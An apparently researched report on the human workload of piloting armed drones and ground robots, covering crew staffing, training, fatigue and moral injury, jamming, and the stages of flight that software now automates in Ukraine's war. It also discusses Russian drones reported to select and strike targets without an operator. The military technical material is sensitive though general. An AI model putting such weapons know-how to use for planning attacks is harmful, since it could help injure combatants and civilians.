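# Autonomous Weapons and the Workload of Remotely Piloting Drones and Ground Robots

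## What remote control of drones and ground robots demands of people

An unmanned vehicle is an aircraft, boat or land vehicle that carries no crew. People usually call the aircraft drones and the land vehicles ground robots or rovers. Armed forces use them to watch an area, carry supplies and attack. Most of the armed ones still depend on remote piloting, in which a person steers one vehicle continuously over a data link while watching the pictures from its cameras. Under the US military's definition, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has activated it. Much of the interest in autonomy comes from the number of trained people that remote piloting requires, which varies a good deal from one vehicle to another.

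The MQ-9 Reaper, the US Air Force's main armed drone, has a wingspan of about 20 metres and can circle over one place for most of a day. Two people fly it, usually from another continent. A first-person-view (FPV) drone is small, typically has four rotors, and is flown by a pilot wearing goggles that show live video from its camera. It flies for minutes, its pilot sits some kilometres away, and many FPV drones carry an explosive charge and do not return. A ground robot moves slowly and can stop without crashing, so its operator is under less time pressure than a pilot. But the operator has to find a way round every ditch and fallen tree through a camera mounted barely above the ground, and hills or buildings that a drone would fly over can cut the robot's radio connection.

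### From planning to return

For a large drone, much of the work comes before take-off. Clausen, in *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial combat air patrol capabilities*, described the sequence for the Reaper and its predecessor, the Predator, when the Air Force kept 60 patrols going around the clock. (RPA, or remotely piloted aircraft, is the Air Force's term for a drone.) A regional commander's order goes down to a squadron's operations director, who makes sure that the crews are trained on the weapons the mission needs. The wing's operations centre finds the people, the aircraft, the control stations and a launch site. An intelligence analyst then briefs the crew on possible targets, the terrain, and armed groups in the area and their habits. The crew at this briefing consists of a pilot, a sensor operator who works the cameras, and a mission intelligence coordinator. Weather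 staff judge whether the aircraft can go. Clausen counted more than 30 Air Force career fields behind the patrols.

*Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes how a crew at an overseas base launches and lands the aircraft, while a crew in the United States flies the rest of the mission. The US crew spends most of that time watching. It searches an area, follows people or vehicles and sometimes fires, then stays to assess the damage. One crew member told the auditors that fighter pilots drop their bombs and go, whereas drone crews are there for 20 hours and see the body parts on the ground.

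In an FPV mission, a small team near the front carries out the same steps. RSI Europe, a drone maker, describes a navigator who leads the team, takes target data from an operations centre and talks the pilot towards the target using landmarks, often with the help of a second drone watching from above. The pilot may never see the target directly. An explosives engineer prepares the drone. Flying can be absorbing. A Ukrainian veteran quoted in Veteran Hub's *UAV Operators' Return to Civilian Life* (2026) rejected the comparison with a computer game and said it felt as though "you no longer had legs, but wings". A one-way drone does not return, and the team prepares the next one. A ground robot's operator usually has to drive the whole route out and back, and if the vehicle gets stuck or tips over, someone may have to fetch it.

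### The data link and why jamming breaks it

A data link carries steering commands to the vehicle and returns video, along with readings such as position and remaining battery charge. A satellite link adds a delay of a second or more between a movement of the controls and the picture that shows its result. The delay matters little high in the air but a great deal near a runway, which is a main reason why a crew close by handles a Reaper's take-off and landing.

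Jamming attacks the receiver. A jammer transmits noise on the frequency to which the receiver is tuned, and once the noise is much stronger than the wanted signal, the receiver can no longer make out the commands. Distance decides most of this. In open air a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance it travels, so for similar antennas the ratio of noise to signal at the drone is roughly

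$$\frac{J}{S} = \frac{P_J}{P_S}\left(\frac{d_S}{d_J}\right)^2$$

where $P_J$ and $P_S$ are the power of the jammer and of the pilot's transmitter, and $d_J$ and $d_S$ are their distances from the drone. With equal power, a pilot 10 kilometres away and a jammer 500 metres away, the noise arrives 400 times as strong as the command. An FPV drone is therefore most likely to lose its pilot in the last stretch before a defended target. It is also flying low by then, where the terrain may block the signal anyway.

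Both sides in Ukraine have worked hard to keep pilots connected to their drones. Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, describes a move from analogue video, which an enemy with a portable receiver could watch, to digital links that hop between frequencies. Drones that had used two main frequency bands in 2023 spread over a far wider range, and jamming units along the front could not cover all of it. Other drones trail a hair-thin optical fibre from a spool and so have no radio link to jam. Some carry software that takes over for the final approach. Ukrainian firms also offer maps of radio dead zones and enemy jamming to help pilots keep their connection, according to Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers*. Fibre does not reduce the need for pilots, because somebody still has to steer each drone all the way.

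### Workload, manpower and training time

Workload is the mental and physical demand on a person at a given moment. Manpower is the number of people needed to keep a vehicle or a mission going, including those who launch, repair, plan and analyse. Training time is how long a newcomer takes to learn the job. Discussions of drones often use a single word, such as "burden", for all three, although one can fall while another rises.

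A patrol needs fewer crews if each works longer hours. Keeping one aircraft up without a break means covering the controls 168 hours a week. If crews work eight-hour shifts five days a week, that takes 168/40 = 4.2 crews. Twelve-hour shifts cut the number to 168/60 = 2.8, a third fewer, but lengthen each crew member's week by half.

*U.S. Air Force Special Operations Command Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operator Fatigue Levels* (Scheiman, Chappelle and Sanford, 2018) examined a squadron that had too few qualified people for its missions, so it had gone from eight-hour to twelve-hour shifts, five days on and two off, with rapid switches between shifts. To reduce the workload, the researchers recommended adding people and returning to eight-hour shifts. Only 72 of the unit's 145 crew members took part, and its leaders had asked for the study because they were already worried, so the findings describe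 one squadron under strain.

Drones need more people per flight than crewed aircraft do, according to Lt. Col. Rob Perrin, a reservist about to train on the Predator. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the length of a crew's duty day limits a crewed flight, while a drone can stay up as long as its fuel lasts because a fresh crew takes over.

Most of the people needed for a Reaper patrol never touch the controls. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges*, which dates from before the Predator's retirement in 2018, put a Predator or Reaper patrol at about 170 people and an RQ-4 Global Hawk patrol at about 260, some 160 of them imagery analysts. The Global Hawk is a high-flying surveillance drone that follows a programmed route with very little hand steering, but it needed more people because it collected far more pictures for analysts to look through. An Air Force spokesman warned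 against comparing the two totals directly because the aircraft are so different. A Reaper patrol's 4.2 crews of two amount to eight or nine people at the controls, about 5% of the 170. Easier steering would reduce their workload but barely change the total number of people needed.

Training time is the hardest demand to pin down because people count it from different starting points. *One Operator, Many Platforms*, a guest commentary for the London defence institute RUSI, gives three to four weeks for one operator of a remotely piloted weapon. A member of Ukraine's Typhoon drone unit, quoted in Isegoria's blog post *It really depends on how skillful the pilot is* (2025), said it takes at least three months to get from scratch to beginner level, partly because FPV pilots must also be able to repair their drones. Matlack and Gill's *Teaching the humans in the loop* (2026) lists 51 days of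 basic military training, five weeks at a drone centre, several more weeks in the soldier's own unit, and then a period shadowing a front-line team. The first two stages alone take 86 days, so three weeks is plausible for a single course but much too short to train a pilot from scratch.

Operators also have to keep training, because jamming and other countermeasures make drones less useful over time. The RUSI commentary cites an estimate that software, sensors and radios need updating every six to twelve weeks, and each update gives operators something new to learn while they are working at high tempo. Matlack and Gill also report that people they interviewed in Ukraine commonly estimated that the pilot's skill accounts for up to 80% of a mission's success. They trace the figure to a drone manufacturer, and nobody seems to have measured it, so it is best read as a strong professional opinion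 that pilots are not interchangeable.

Training a Reaper crew takes about a year in all. GAO found that the course at the main training unit had grown from 49 training days in 2009 to 83 by 2019, while the Air Force still based the number of instructors on the old course. In June 2019 a commander suspended about 15% of the training because there were too few instructors, although the job graduates went on to do was no easier than before.

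### Staffing figures, old and new

Many of the American numbers in circulation date from a shortage that has since ended. In July 2015 the Air Force Secretary said that drone crews were flying 850 to 900 hours a year, four times as much as pilots of crewed aircraft, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The RPA Fix* reported that the training school was producing little more than half the pilots required. According to GAO, in September 2019 there were 1,320 pilots for 1,652 funded posts, a gap of 20%, and 919 sensor operators for 1,277 posts, a gap of 28%. The number of pilots had been rising, but so had the number of posts. The shortage also perpetuated itself, because squadrons that lost experienced crew had fewer people to send as instructors, so fewer new crews were trained.

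By 2024 GAO had closed its main staffing recommendation, after the Air Force showed that it had given drone units the regular breaks from combat it had promised since 2017. Officials said high retention and reduced requirements gave them enough people to do so, which means the Air Force closed part of the staffing gap by asking for less. In May 2026 the pressing shortage was of aircraft. Air Force Times' *Air Force MQ-9 fleet drops to 135 aircraft after Iran combat losses* (2026) reports that the Reaper fleet was about 54 aircraft below its long-standing floor of 189, though the service was still flying 56 round-the-clock patrols.

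Ukraine and Russia need a growing number of people to operate drones. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, a reprint of an *Economist* article from March 2026, says that even the smallest drone can require up to six people to control and maintain unless it follows a pre-programmed path. Resilience Media puts an FPV strike team at three to six people: a pilot, a navigator, a technician and a security detail. An officer interviewed in Kyiv Post's *World's Best Combat Drone Pilots* described a basic team of three. The RUSI commentary's figure of one operator per drone is compatible with these because it counts only the person steering, not the whole team.

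Estimates for a whole army need more care, because the number of people depends as much on how many drones each team launches a day as on the size of the team. Resilience Media reasons that Ukraine's aim of producing around 19,000 FPV drones a day implies tens of thousands of trained specialists. If every team of three to six launched one drone a day, 19,000 drones would occupy 57,000 to 114,000 people. If every team launched five, a fifth as many people would be enough, before counting rest and rotation. The totals are certainly large. In The Kyiv Independent's *Russia 'ripping off' Ukraine's drone forces success, Unmanned Systems Forces commander says* (2026), the Ukrainian commander Robert Brovdi put Russia's drone personnel at 86,000 at the start of 2026 and 114,000 by May 1, though this is an adversary's estimate.

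### Fatigue and stress

The best-known evidence on strain among drone crews comes from Air Force researchers who surveyed more than 800 Predator, Reaper and Global Hawk crew members between 2009 and 2011. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Many RPA Operators Feel under High Stress* reported that 46% of Predator and Reaper pilots and 41% of their sensor operators described high operational stress. The researchers attributed it mainly to long hours, frequent shift changes, too few people and the tedium of watching sensor feeds, and less often to exposure to combat. The Global Hawk results support that explanation, since 44% of its pilots and 48% of its sensor operators also reported high stress, even though the aircraft carries no weapons and needs little steering.

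Scheiman and colleagues cite earlier Air Force studies in which 26% of active-duty drone crew reported emotional exhaustion, compared with 14% in the National Guard and reserves. About 62% of special operations drone crew in those studies slept six hours or less. GAO's auditors held 14 focus groups with 105 crew members at three bases. In 12 groups, participants said it was hard to get enough sleep, and in 12 they blamed the work for harm to their necks, backs, eyes or hearing. Their shifts rotated every five to eight weeks, although health staff at one base said that three to four months on the same shift would let the body adjust. The focus groups do not represent the whole force, and all of these findings predate the breaks from combat that the Air Force later introduced.

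Participants in 13 of the 14 groups also said that witnessing or causing violence had done psychological harm. Post-traumatic stress disorder appears to be less common among drone operators than among deployed troops. *The War You Never Leave* (2025) cites a survey in which 4.3% of participating Air Force drone operators reported moderate to severe symptoms, compared with 10 to 18% of troops returning from deployment. The rate in military medical records is under 1%, so either many cases go unrecorded or the survey picks up milder ones.

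Recent research looks more at moral injury, the lasting distress that follows when people do or witness something that violates their own values. Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel*, analysed questionnaires from about 370 people. Moral injury was most closely related to events that involved non-combatants or made people feel responsible, and people with more support from leaders tended to feel less betrayed. Exposure mattered about twice as much as social support. The questionnaires cannot establish cause, and the people worst affected may already have left the service. The results are compatible with the survey of 2009 to 2011, which asked about a different thing. Bad schedules can exhaust a large share of a force while a few events do deeper damage to some of its members.

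The 2026 review *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* adds that operators' watchfulness tends to turn into rumination over past decisions, and that moving quickly from combat to family life puts a strain on them that deployed soldiers do not face. Nearly all of this evidence concerns American crews who work in safety and drive home after a shift. An FPV team that needs its own security detail also faces physical danger, and there is even less research on ground robot operators. In the defence act for fiscal year 2026, Congress ordered a new study of mental health among drone pilots, sensor operators and intelligence staff, according to SOAA's *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare*.

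## The piloting tasks that software takes over in the air

Software has taken over some stages of an armed drone's flight much more fully than others. Most of the recent evidence comes from Ukraine, which is short of pilots and faces heavy Russian jamming of its radio links.

In June 2025 neither the Russian nor the Ukrainian army was using drones with artificial intelligence (AI) at scale, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). Drones that could recognise images still needed an operator for general guidance, especially to identify the target. Ukrainian drone makers were forecasting pilotless missions within months. By late 2026 software was doing much more of the flying, but on the Ukrainian side a person usually still chose the target.

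### Planning the route and launching

Pilots or navigators used to plan the flight path from maps, the weather and whatever their unit knew about enemy jammers. Maps of radio dead zones now do part of this work. Farsight Vision, a Ukrainian company, supplies them along with three-dimensional terrain maps made from drone footage, according to Euromaidan Press. Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian unit that flies heavy bomber drones, already uses planning software in combat, and its bombers then fly the planned routes with little help. People still choose the target and the time of attack, and the quality of the plan depends on having the latest information about where the jammers are.

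Russia may also be automating the planning of its long-range raids. Colonel Yurii Cherevashchenko, deputy commander of Ukraine's air force for air defence, pointed to attacks on the Odesa region that came in waves with short pauses between them, which he thought would be harder to coordinate without automated systems. Adevărul's *Rusia folosește tot mai mult inteligența artificială în războiul cu drone* notes that this is his own assessment, and he added that the extent of Russia's use of AI is hard to judge.

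Launch has changed the least. For most small drones, someone still has to carry the aircraft into the open, fit the battery and explosive charge, and get back under cover. A catapult simplifies take-off for the Backfire, a fixed-wing Ukrainian bomber described in Trench Art's *Ukraine's Backfire Bombers Accurately Lead Their Targets*, but people still have to set up the catapult and load the bombs.

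Automatic launch would help most with interceptors, the small drones that ram or blow up attacking drones in the air, because their pilots are on duty around the clock. The Ukrainian manufacturer SkyFall is testing interceptors that would take off as soon as radar detects a raid, Varenikova writes in *Ucrania usa la IA para derribar drones de Rusia*, a New York Times report from mid-2026. But Yevhen Lesin, an officer in Ukraine's Nemesis drone brigade, told the Ukrainian defence outlet Oboronka that launching drones automatically from ground robots creates technical problems and needs more people.

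### The flight out and the pilot's hours

Pilots on long bombing missions used to spend most of the flight holding a course. Lasar's Group strikes targets 35 to 60 kilometres from the launch site, more than 25 minutes' flight each way, and its mass raids needed one pilot per bomber. Euromaidan Press reports that the unit's route software now lets one pilot handle up to five bombers, connecting to each for a few minutes to line up the strike.

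The pilot time saved depends on whether one counts the whole raid or only the minutes at the controls. Suppose that $N$ bombers each fly for $t$ minutes in each direction and that each strike takes $s$ minutes of a pilot's attention. With one pilot per bomber, the raid takes $N(2t+s)$ pilot-minutes. If software flies the bombers to and from their targets, a single pilot can handle the strikes one after another. With take-offs $s$ minutes apart, the raid then lasts $2t+Ns$ minutes from the first take-off to the last landing, and the pilot is at the controls for $Ns$ minutes.

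Three minutes per strike is a reasonable reading of "a few". The 25-minute flight fits the nearer targets, 35 kilometres away, if the bombers fly at 84 kilometres an hour. At that speed, they take about 43 minutes to reach a target 60 kilometres away. The pilot-minutes for five bombers are then as follows.

| How the unit flies the raid | Target at 35 km | Target at 60 km |
|---|---|---|
| One pilot per bomber | 265 | 445 |
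| One pilot for all five, on duty for the whole raid | 65 | 101 |
| One pilot for all five, counting only time at the controls | 15 | 15 |

Even if the pilot can do nothing else between strikes, the raid takes about a quarter of the pilot hours it used to. The larger saving of around 95% would require the pilot to do other useful work while the bombers are in transit, such as striking with a second group. Five bombers still need people on the ground to arm, launch and recover them, so the whole team shrinks by a smaller proportion than the number of pilots does. One pilot can handle at most five bombers, and it is unclear how often one pilot handles that many.

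The unit turned to automation because its flights grew longer. Its deputy commander, call sign Phoenix, said in LB.ua's *How UAV pilot training has evolved over four years of war* (2026) that it began launching bombers remotely in May 2022, at ranges of 3 to 5 kilometres. Those flights take two to four minutes at 84 kilometres an hour, which leaves little to automate. Some of the unit's aircraft can now reach targets 65 kilometres away.

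When pilots stop watching the journey, they lose the chance to spot other targets on the way. Phoenix, who also flies reconnaissance drones, described looking over the landscape on the way to a target more than 60 kilometres away, noticing a rocket launcher firing and reporting its position. When a bomber flies its route automatically, such sightings are missed unless a person or another program is watching its video.

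### Navigating without satellites

Jammers block satellite positioning as well as the pilot's commands. A pilot who lost the satellite signal but still had video could steer by roads, rivers and villages. Software has two main substitutes for satellite positioning. One uses inertial sensors to measure the drone's acceleration and rotation, then calculates how far and in which direction it has moved. Small measurement errors accumulate, and over a short flight, doubling the flight time roughly quadruples the position error caused by a constant error in measured acceleration. The other method corrects this drift by comparing the camera's view of the ground with a stored map.

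Irina Terekh, chief executive of the Ukrainian weapons maker Fire Point, said in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (September 2026) that her company uses this kind of visual comparison for the final correction towards a target. She thinks it does not much change how the company uses drones, because a person should still make the final decision. Map matching also needs a camera that can see the ground, and bad weather still causes sensor failures, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and manufacturers.

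Other programs help preserve the radio link. The Ghost Dragon, a reconnaissance drone described in IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*, continuously scans for unjammed radio bands and lets its operator switch among six of them. Without such a program, the crew has to find a clear frequency itself. Phoenix complained that a radio setting "works today, doesn't work tomorrow".

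Navigation without satellite positioning is now mature enough for mass use on strike drones that fly well beyond the front. Ukraine has used such drones in large numbers since late 2025, according to *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore research school. The best known is the Hornet, an American-made one-way drone with a range of about 150 kilometres. According to the commentary, AI guidance removes the need for a link to the operator. However, the Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine’s Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026) reports that Russian military bloggers credit the Hornet's success to both its AI and its connection through Starlink, the satellite internet service. If they are right, an operator can probably follow the drone for most of its flight, and the software has to fly it alone only when the connection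 fails. The bloggers are on the side these drones attack and have no inside knowledge of how the drones work.

### Searching an area

Searching is slow work that depends on judgement. Phoenix described reconnaissance pilots who fly for about three hours, notice vehicle tracks, spot something odd nearby, change the camera angle and make out a hidden position. They send its coordinates to the strike team and spend up to an hour flying home.

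In reconnaissance, software has taken over the flying, but pilots still do most of the watching. The Ukrainian company Sine Engineering makes a module that lets a Mavic, a small commercial quadcopter, fly to an observation point by itself, stay there for 30 to 40 minutes and return. The pilot only turns the camera, so one person can run several drones. Watching one place around the clock takes 36 to 48 such flights a day, and before automation a pilot had to fly each one out and back, which explains the demand. Andrii Chulyk, the company's chief executive, estimates that reconnaissance accounts for 70 to 80% of the present need for autonomy. His company sells the modules, but the estimate is consistent with how much of pilots' time these flights take. How well one person can watch several video feeds at once is a separate problem.

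Some strike drones can search an area for targets on their own. An expert quoted by UNN described an operator flying the drone to the target area, where it looks for the target alone if the link fails. He thought full autonomy over a 200-kilometre flight was too risky because an error on the way could endanger friendly troops or civilians. In May 2025 a Ukrainian minister announced a mothership that carries two FPV drones up to 300 kilometres and can find and strike targets by itself. The Institute for the Study of War judged that its actual autonomy was unclear because testing had only begun.

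Russia's V2U has probably gone further than any of these. Ukrainian specialists who examined captured V2Us found no components for a link to an operator, but found enough computing power to run recognition software on board. From this and the drones' behavior, CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (April 2026) concludes that Russia has likely used a fully autonomous system in combat and has kept developing it despite civilian casualties. The Institute for the Study of War found in June 2025 that AI drones generally needed guidance, but it also described a likely exception, a Russian drone very similar to the V2U that needed no operator to approve the strike. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 of these drones a day, in groups of two to six.

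### Recognising the target

A pilot recognises a vehicle from its shape, its surroundings and often what a colleague has just said about it. Recognition software compares the camera picture with patterns it has learned from earlier footage. Oleksii Hetman, a military analyst interviewed by UNN, pointed out that the software lacks an operator's understanding of the situation.

Reports differ on how far away the software works. CSIS reported that the range had grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. In May 2025 a Ukrainian manufacturer cited by the Institute for the Study of War said FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. Both claims come from the industry and may describe different drones, since a cheap FPV camera shows much less detail than the equipment on a larger aircraft.

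The evidence on camouflage is also mixed. CSIS reports that the software can see through decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, but the same study lists camouflaged targets among the unsolved problems. In footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet drone locked onto an armoured vehicle but swerved into a pile of debris at the last moment. On December 3, 2026, UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* cited Rob Lee, an analyst at the US-based Foreign Policy Research Institute, as saying that automatic recognition still makes a significant number of errors.

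Detection software is most useful to interceptor pilots, who have to find a small object against open sky. Their usual target is the Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities in large numbers. The Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law makes a module that scans the sky and, according to the company, detects a Shahed from twice as far away as a person can. SkyFall trained its system on more than 10,000 videos of interceptions. Varenikova watched a test in which a SkyFall pilot steered the interceptor up by hand. The software found a dummy Shahed long before the pilot could and marked it with a green square. The pilot flew closer until the silhouette was clear, told the software to track it and let go of the controls. When the interceptor was near enough, the pilot pressed a button to attack.

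SkyFall applied the same idea to targets on the ground. When a pilot pointed at spots near a moving van, the software shifted the aim onto the vehicle. It also locked onto a colleague who was playing a Russian soldier, then waited for the pilot to order an attack or call it off. According to Varenikova, telling friend from enemy remains difficult, so the pilot has to do more than confirm that an object is there.

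### The final approach

The last stretch of an FPV drone's flight is the hardest to fly, because the drone is fast and the target may be moving. It is also where the pilot is most likely to lose the link. Terminal guidance is software that steers a weapon over this stretch to a target already chosen.

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of The Fourth Law's Lupynis drone, whose software takes over for the last 500 metres. The pilot flew by hand, selected a moving car and saw a red flash, which meant the software had locked on. He let go of the stick, and the drone flew itself to the car. Earlier systems followed a patch of pixels, which could slide off the target as the drone drew near. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the company's founder, said in the Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian startup says its drones could work on their own* that his software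 identifies the vehicle, tracks its outline and steers for the middle.

Terminal guidance relieves the pilot at the most demanding moment but saves very little time. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. Phoenix compared an FPV mission to ten minutes on a quad bike, and 18 seconds is 3% of that. Until the software locks on, the pilot still has to fly the drone through the jamming and find the target. The manufacturer cited by the Institute for the Study of War said in 2025 that quadcopters with image recognition were failing at this stage, because Ukrainian forces struggled to get them close enough to the target to use it.

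That may be why Phoenix said that homing does not make a pilot's work easier. He thinks it improves efficiency and makes the unit less likely to lose the drone. His unit steers its FPV drones through optical fibre and avoids homing, because it was tired of reconfiguring radios. It keeps software aids on its Starlink-connected bombers, where they help the pilot drop munitions more accurately in certain conditions.

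He also said that a pilot learns these aids in half an hour. CSIS reports that training on autonomous functions takes from 30 minutes to a day. In Phoenix's unit, the half hour is in addition to a month-long basic course in aerodynamics, communications and mission software.

The approach is most automated in interceptor drones. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, said in 2026 that the start-up MaXon had automated 95% of the interception process. Once an operator has selected the target and authorised the attack, the system guides the interceptor to the Shahed drone, identifies the Shahed and flies the interceptor into it. The system could not yet launch an interceptor by itself.

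### Coming back

The return is often the easiest stage of a reusable drone's flight to automate. Sine Engineering's Mavics fly home by themselves, and the Backfire comes down by parachute, so no pilot has to land it. Landing is still a problem for larger drones that need a runway. Ukraine has converted aircraft into reusable bombers that carry 550-pound bombs, and Trench Art's *Ukraine's 'High Speed' Pilotless Bombers Are Lobbing 550-Pound Bombs* describes two possible ways to land them. One is an automatic landing system, which may cost too much for a relatively cheap drone. The other is for a pilot to take over for the last few minutes, as Predator and Reaper crews have long done. Which method Ukraine uses is unclear.

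### What has changed since mid-2025

Terminal guidance has moved from trials to regular use. Dozens of Ukrainian units now fly the Lupynis, according to NPR. Smith (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s autonomous weapons makers push for industrial scale* that Major Maksym Gromov's unit launched 608 of them in five months, and that most of its hits were on moving vehicles and people. In 2025, the manufacturer cited by the Institute for the Study of War had named moving targets as a weakness. Gromov's figures suggest that this problem has eased, though they come from an event that the drone's maker helped to organise.

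Most drones still lack the software. CSIS counted 10,000 AI-enhanced drones on order in 2024, equal to about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine built that year. Gromov said in March 2026 that automated terminal guidance on even half of the drones Ukraine buys would transform the battlefield.

The change is clearer further behind the front. RSIS counts 130 strikes by intermediate-range drones on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026, after a rise that began in January. If most of those drones used AI guidance, as the commentary suggests, the institute's finding that neither army used such drones at scale no longer holds for Ukraine.

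Developers' forecasts of full autonomy have fared worse. In July 2025 Azhnyuk expected the first demonstrations by the end of that year, although he described targeting over the last stretch as only the first of five steps. Later in 2025, in the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, he suggested that thousands of fully automated interceptors could be in place by the end of 2026. Yuriy Myronenko, a deputy defence minister, told the BBC that no such system existed yet, though some devices had part of it. In April 2026, according to RBC-Ukraine's *One operator, multiple drones* (2026), companies were still developing a way for one pilot to control several interceptors, and in mid-2026 Varenikova found that a pilot could run only one mission at a time. By then SkyFall had recorded dozens of AI-assisted interceptions since November 2025, out of thousands in all. By October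 2026 Azhnyuk described drones that designate their own targets as "some years in the future".

Ukraine's drones have therefore needed an operator's general guidance for longer than their makers expected, although each operator now does less by hand. Russia appears to be moving faster towards drones that work without an operator. It struck Kyiv on December 2, 2026, with drones that have an autonomous guidance system, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, and some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets on their own. How often these designs choose the wrong target is not publicly known.

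## Why ground robots are harder to hand over to software

One pilot can run up to five of Lasar's Group's bombers because the flight to the target is the easiest part of a raid to automate. For a ground robot, the journey is the hardest part to automate. Bidochko observes in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (2026) that a ground robot has to cross the shell craters, clay, undergrowth and ruins that a drone flies over.

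### Terrain, cameras and radio links

The software in self-driving cars works on well-structured, predictable roads. Off-road software has progressed more slowly, which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, attributes to complex terrain and the need to cross it at a useful speed, according to SIGNAL Media. Near the front in Ukraine, a robot may have to cross or avoid mud, snow, mines, wrecked vehicles and craters. Tamar Jacoby, who spent time with Ukrainian robot crews for Washington Monthly (2026), also reports a newer hazard, tangles of optical fibre left behind by drones.

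Stored maps also help ground robots less than they help drones. Villages and rivers don't move, so a drone can navigate by them for months, but a ground robot's map has to show every pit and trench, and one rainstorm can change the route. A staff officer in Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade, call sign Shuhai, said in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s First Robot-Only Assault* that the maps need updating almost daily.

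Human drivers also struggle with ground robots. Jorge Rivero, a former US Marine bomb-disposal technician, described in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute how he once spent nearly forty minutes inching a robot down a shallow ravine in Afghanistan. None of its four cameras showed what the tracks were about to hit, so he stopped every few metres and tried to piece together the view from their grainy pictures. His team's missions failed most often because buildings or ditches between the operator and the robot cut the radio link.

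Longer routes have made the control link harder to maintain. Bidochko writes that many early Ukrainian robots were built for a control range of two to five kilometres, but supply routes now run 15 to 20 kilometres through areas under enemy drone surveillance. Crews switch between radio, optical fibre, Starlink and relay drones. Even without interference, Starlink often cannot carry continuous video from an armed robot, and Russia has used dedicated equipment to jam its frequencies since mid-2026. Trees can also interrupt the satellite connection, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank.

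Near the front, an operator cannot safely stop the robot while deciding what to do, because a stationary robot is an easy target. Jacoby writes that nothing spotted from the air in the "kill zone" around the front, which is about 30 kilometres wide, survives more than a few minutes.

### What the robots do in Ukraine

Ukraine's ground robots completed a record 31,398 missions in October 2026, according to Defence Ministry figures in the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). Kabachynskyi's *Ukraine’s Robot Army Is Now Running 7,000 Missions a Month* (2026) gives a count of 2,931 for November 2025. The ministry's monthly figures, listed in Channel 24's *Українські військові встановили рекорд із застосування НРК* (2026), add up to about 171,000 missions in the first ten months of 2026. Better recording may account for part of the rise,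 because units earn points towards new equipment for each confirmed mission and so have a reason to record every one.

Between January and May 2026, the number of units using ground robots rose from 117 to 230, according to Bidochko. Monthly missions rose from 7,511 to 14,059, so the average unit ran 64 missions in January and 61 in May. The growth came from more units using robots, while missions per unit stayed about the same, as one would expect if every robot still occupies an operator.

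On most missions, ground robots carry supplies, in loads of 200 to 300 kilograms. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, one of Ukraine's most experienced robot users, about 95% of tasks are supply or evacuation and 2% are combat. Its robots delivered 300 tons in January 2026, ten times as much as a year earlier. Robots also lay and clear mines and haul timber for bunkers, a job in which soldiers were often killed or wounded.

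The 3rd Assault Brigade reports that robots carry out all its battlefield evacuations, but UA.NEWS's *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026) puts their share of all medical evacuations nationwide at no more than 0.3%. The national total probably includes the later stages by ambulance, and few units have as many robots as the 3rd. Evacuations by robot are slow and dangerous. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, a robot took 12 hours to fetch a wounded soldier from 12 kilometres away and survived a hit from an FPV drone. A medic who took part in another such evacuation told CEPA that 95 out of 100 missions like it would fail.

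Armed robots attract the most attention. In late 2025 one robot with a machine gun held a position for 45 days while its operators stayed about four kilometres behind the line. It needed servicing and reloading every 48 hours, according to the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*. In July 2026 an unmanned boat landed an armed robot with AI-assisted targeting on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit. In a recent assault near Lyman, 28 ground robots took part.

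### How many people each robot needs

Jacoby watched the 3rd Assault Brigade send three explosive-laden robots towards a Russian bunker overnight. Three operators each steered one robot, while a navigator and a commander gave directions. After five hours, the robots were a few kilometres short of the target when one Russian drone hit two of them, and the explosion destroyed the third. The crew had spent 25 person-hours on the failed mission, although the unit says 75% of its robots reach their targets and complete their missions.

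Supply runs are also long. A soldier quoted by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, said that his unit's robot made 18 trips in a month and spent 88.5 hours on the move, or about 4.9 hours a trip. If that were typical, October's 31,398 missions would have required around 154,000 hours of driving, or about 900 people working full time that month. This estimate is rough because it relies on one robot's month, and it leaves out navigators, loaders, and the repair workshops of ten to twelve people that Ukrainian brigades keep within their drone battalions.

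### The attack near Kharkiv in December 2024

Ukraine's first assault using only unmanned vehicles shows how much preparation ground operations require. The Khartiia Brigade attacked Russian positions north of Kharkiv in December 2024. In the US Army analysis *Ukraine’s Uncrewed Air and Ground Systems Teaming Marks a Watershed Moment*, Boyer (2025) counts more than 50 unmanned systems, including ground robots with machine guns, others carrying explosives, and several kinds of drone. A brigade officer put the number at around 30 in The Counteroffensive's *Inside Ukraine's historic first all-drone assault on Russian positions* (2025). The larger count may include reconnaissance drones that the smaller one leaves out.

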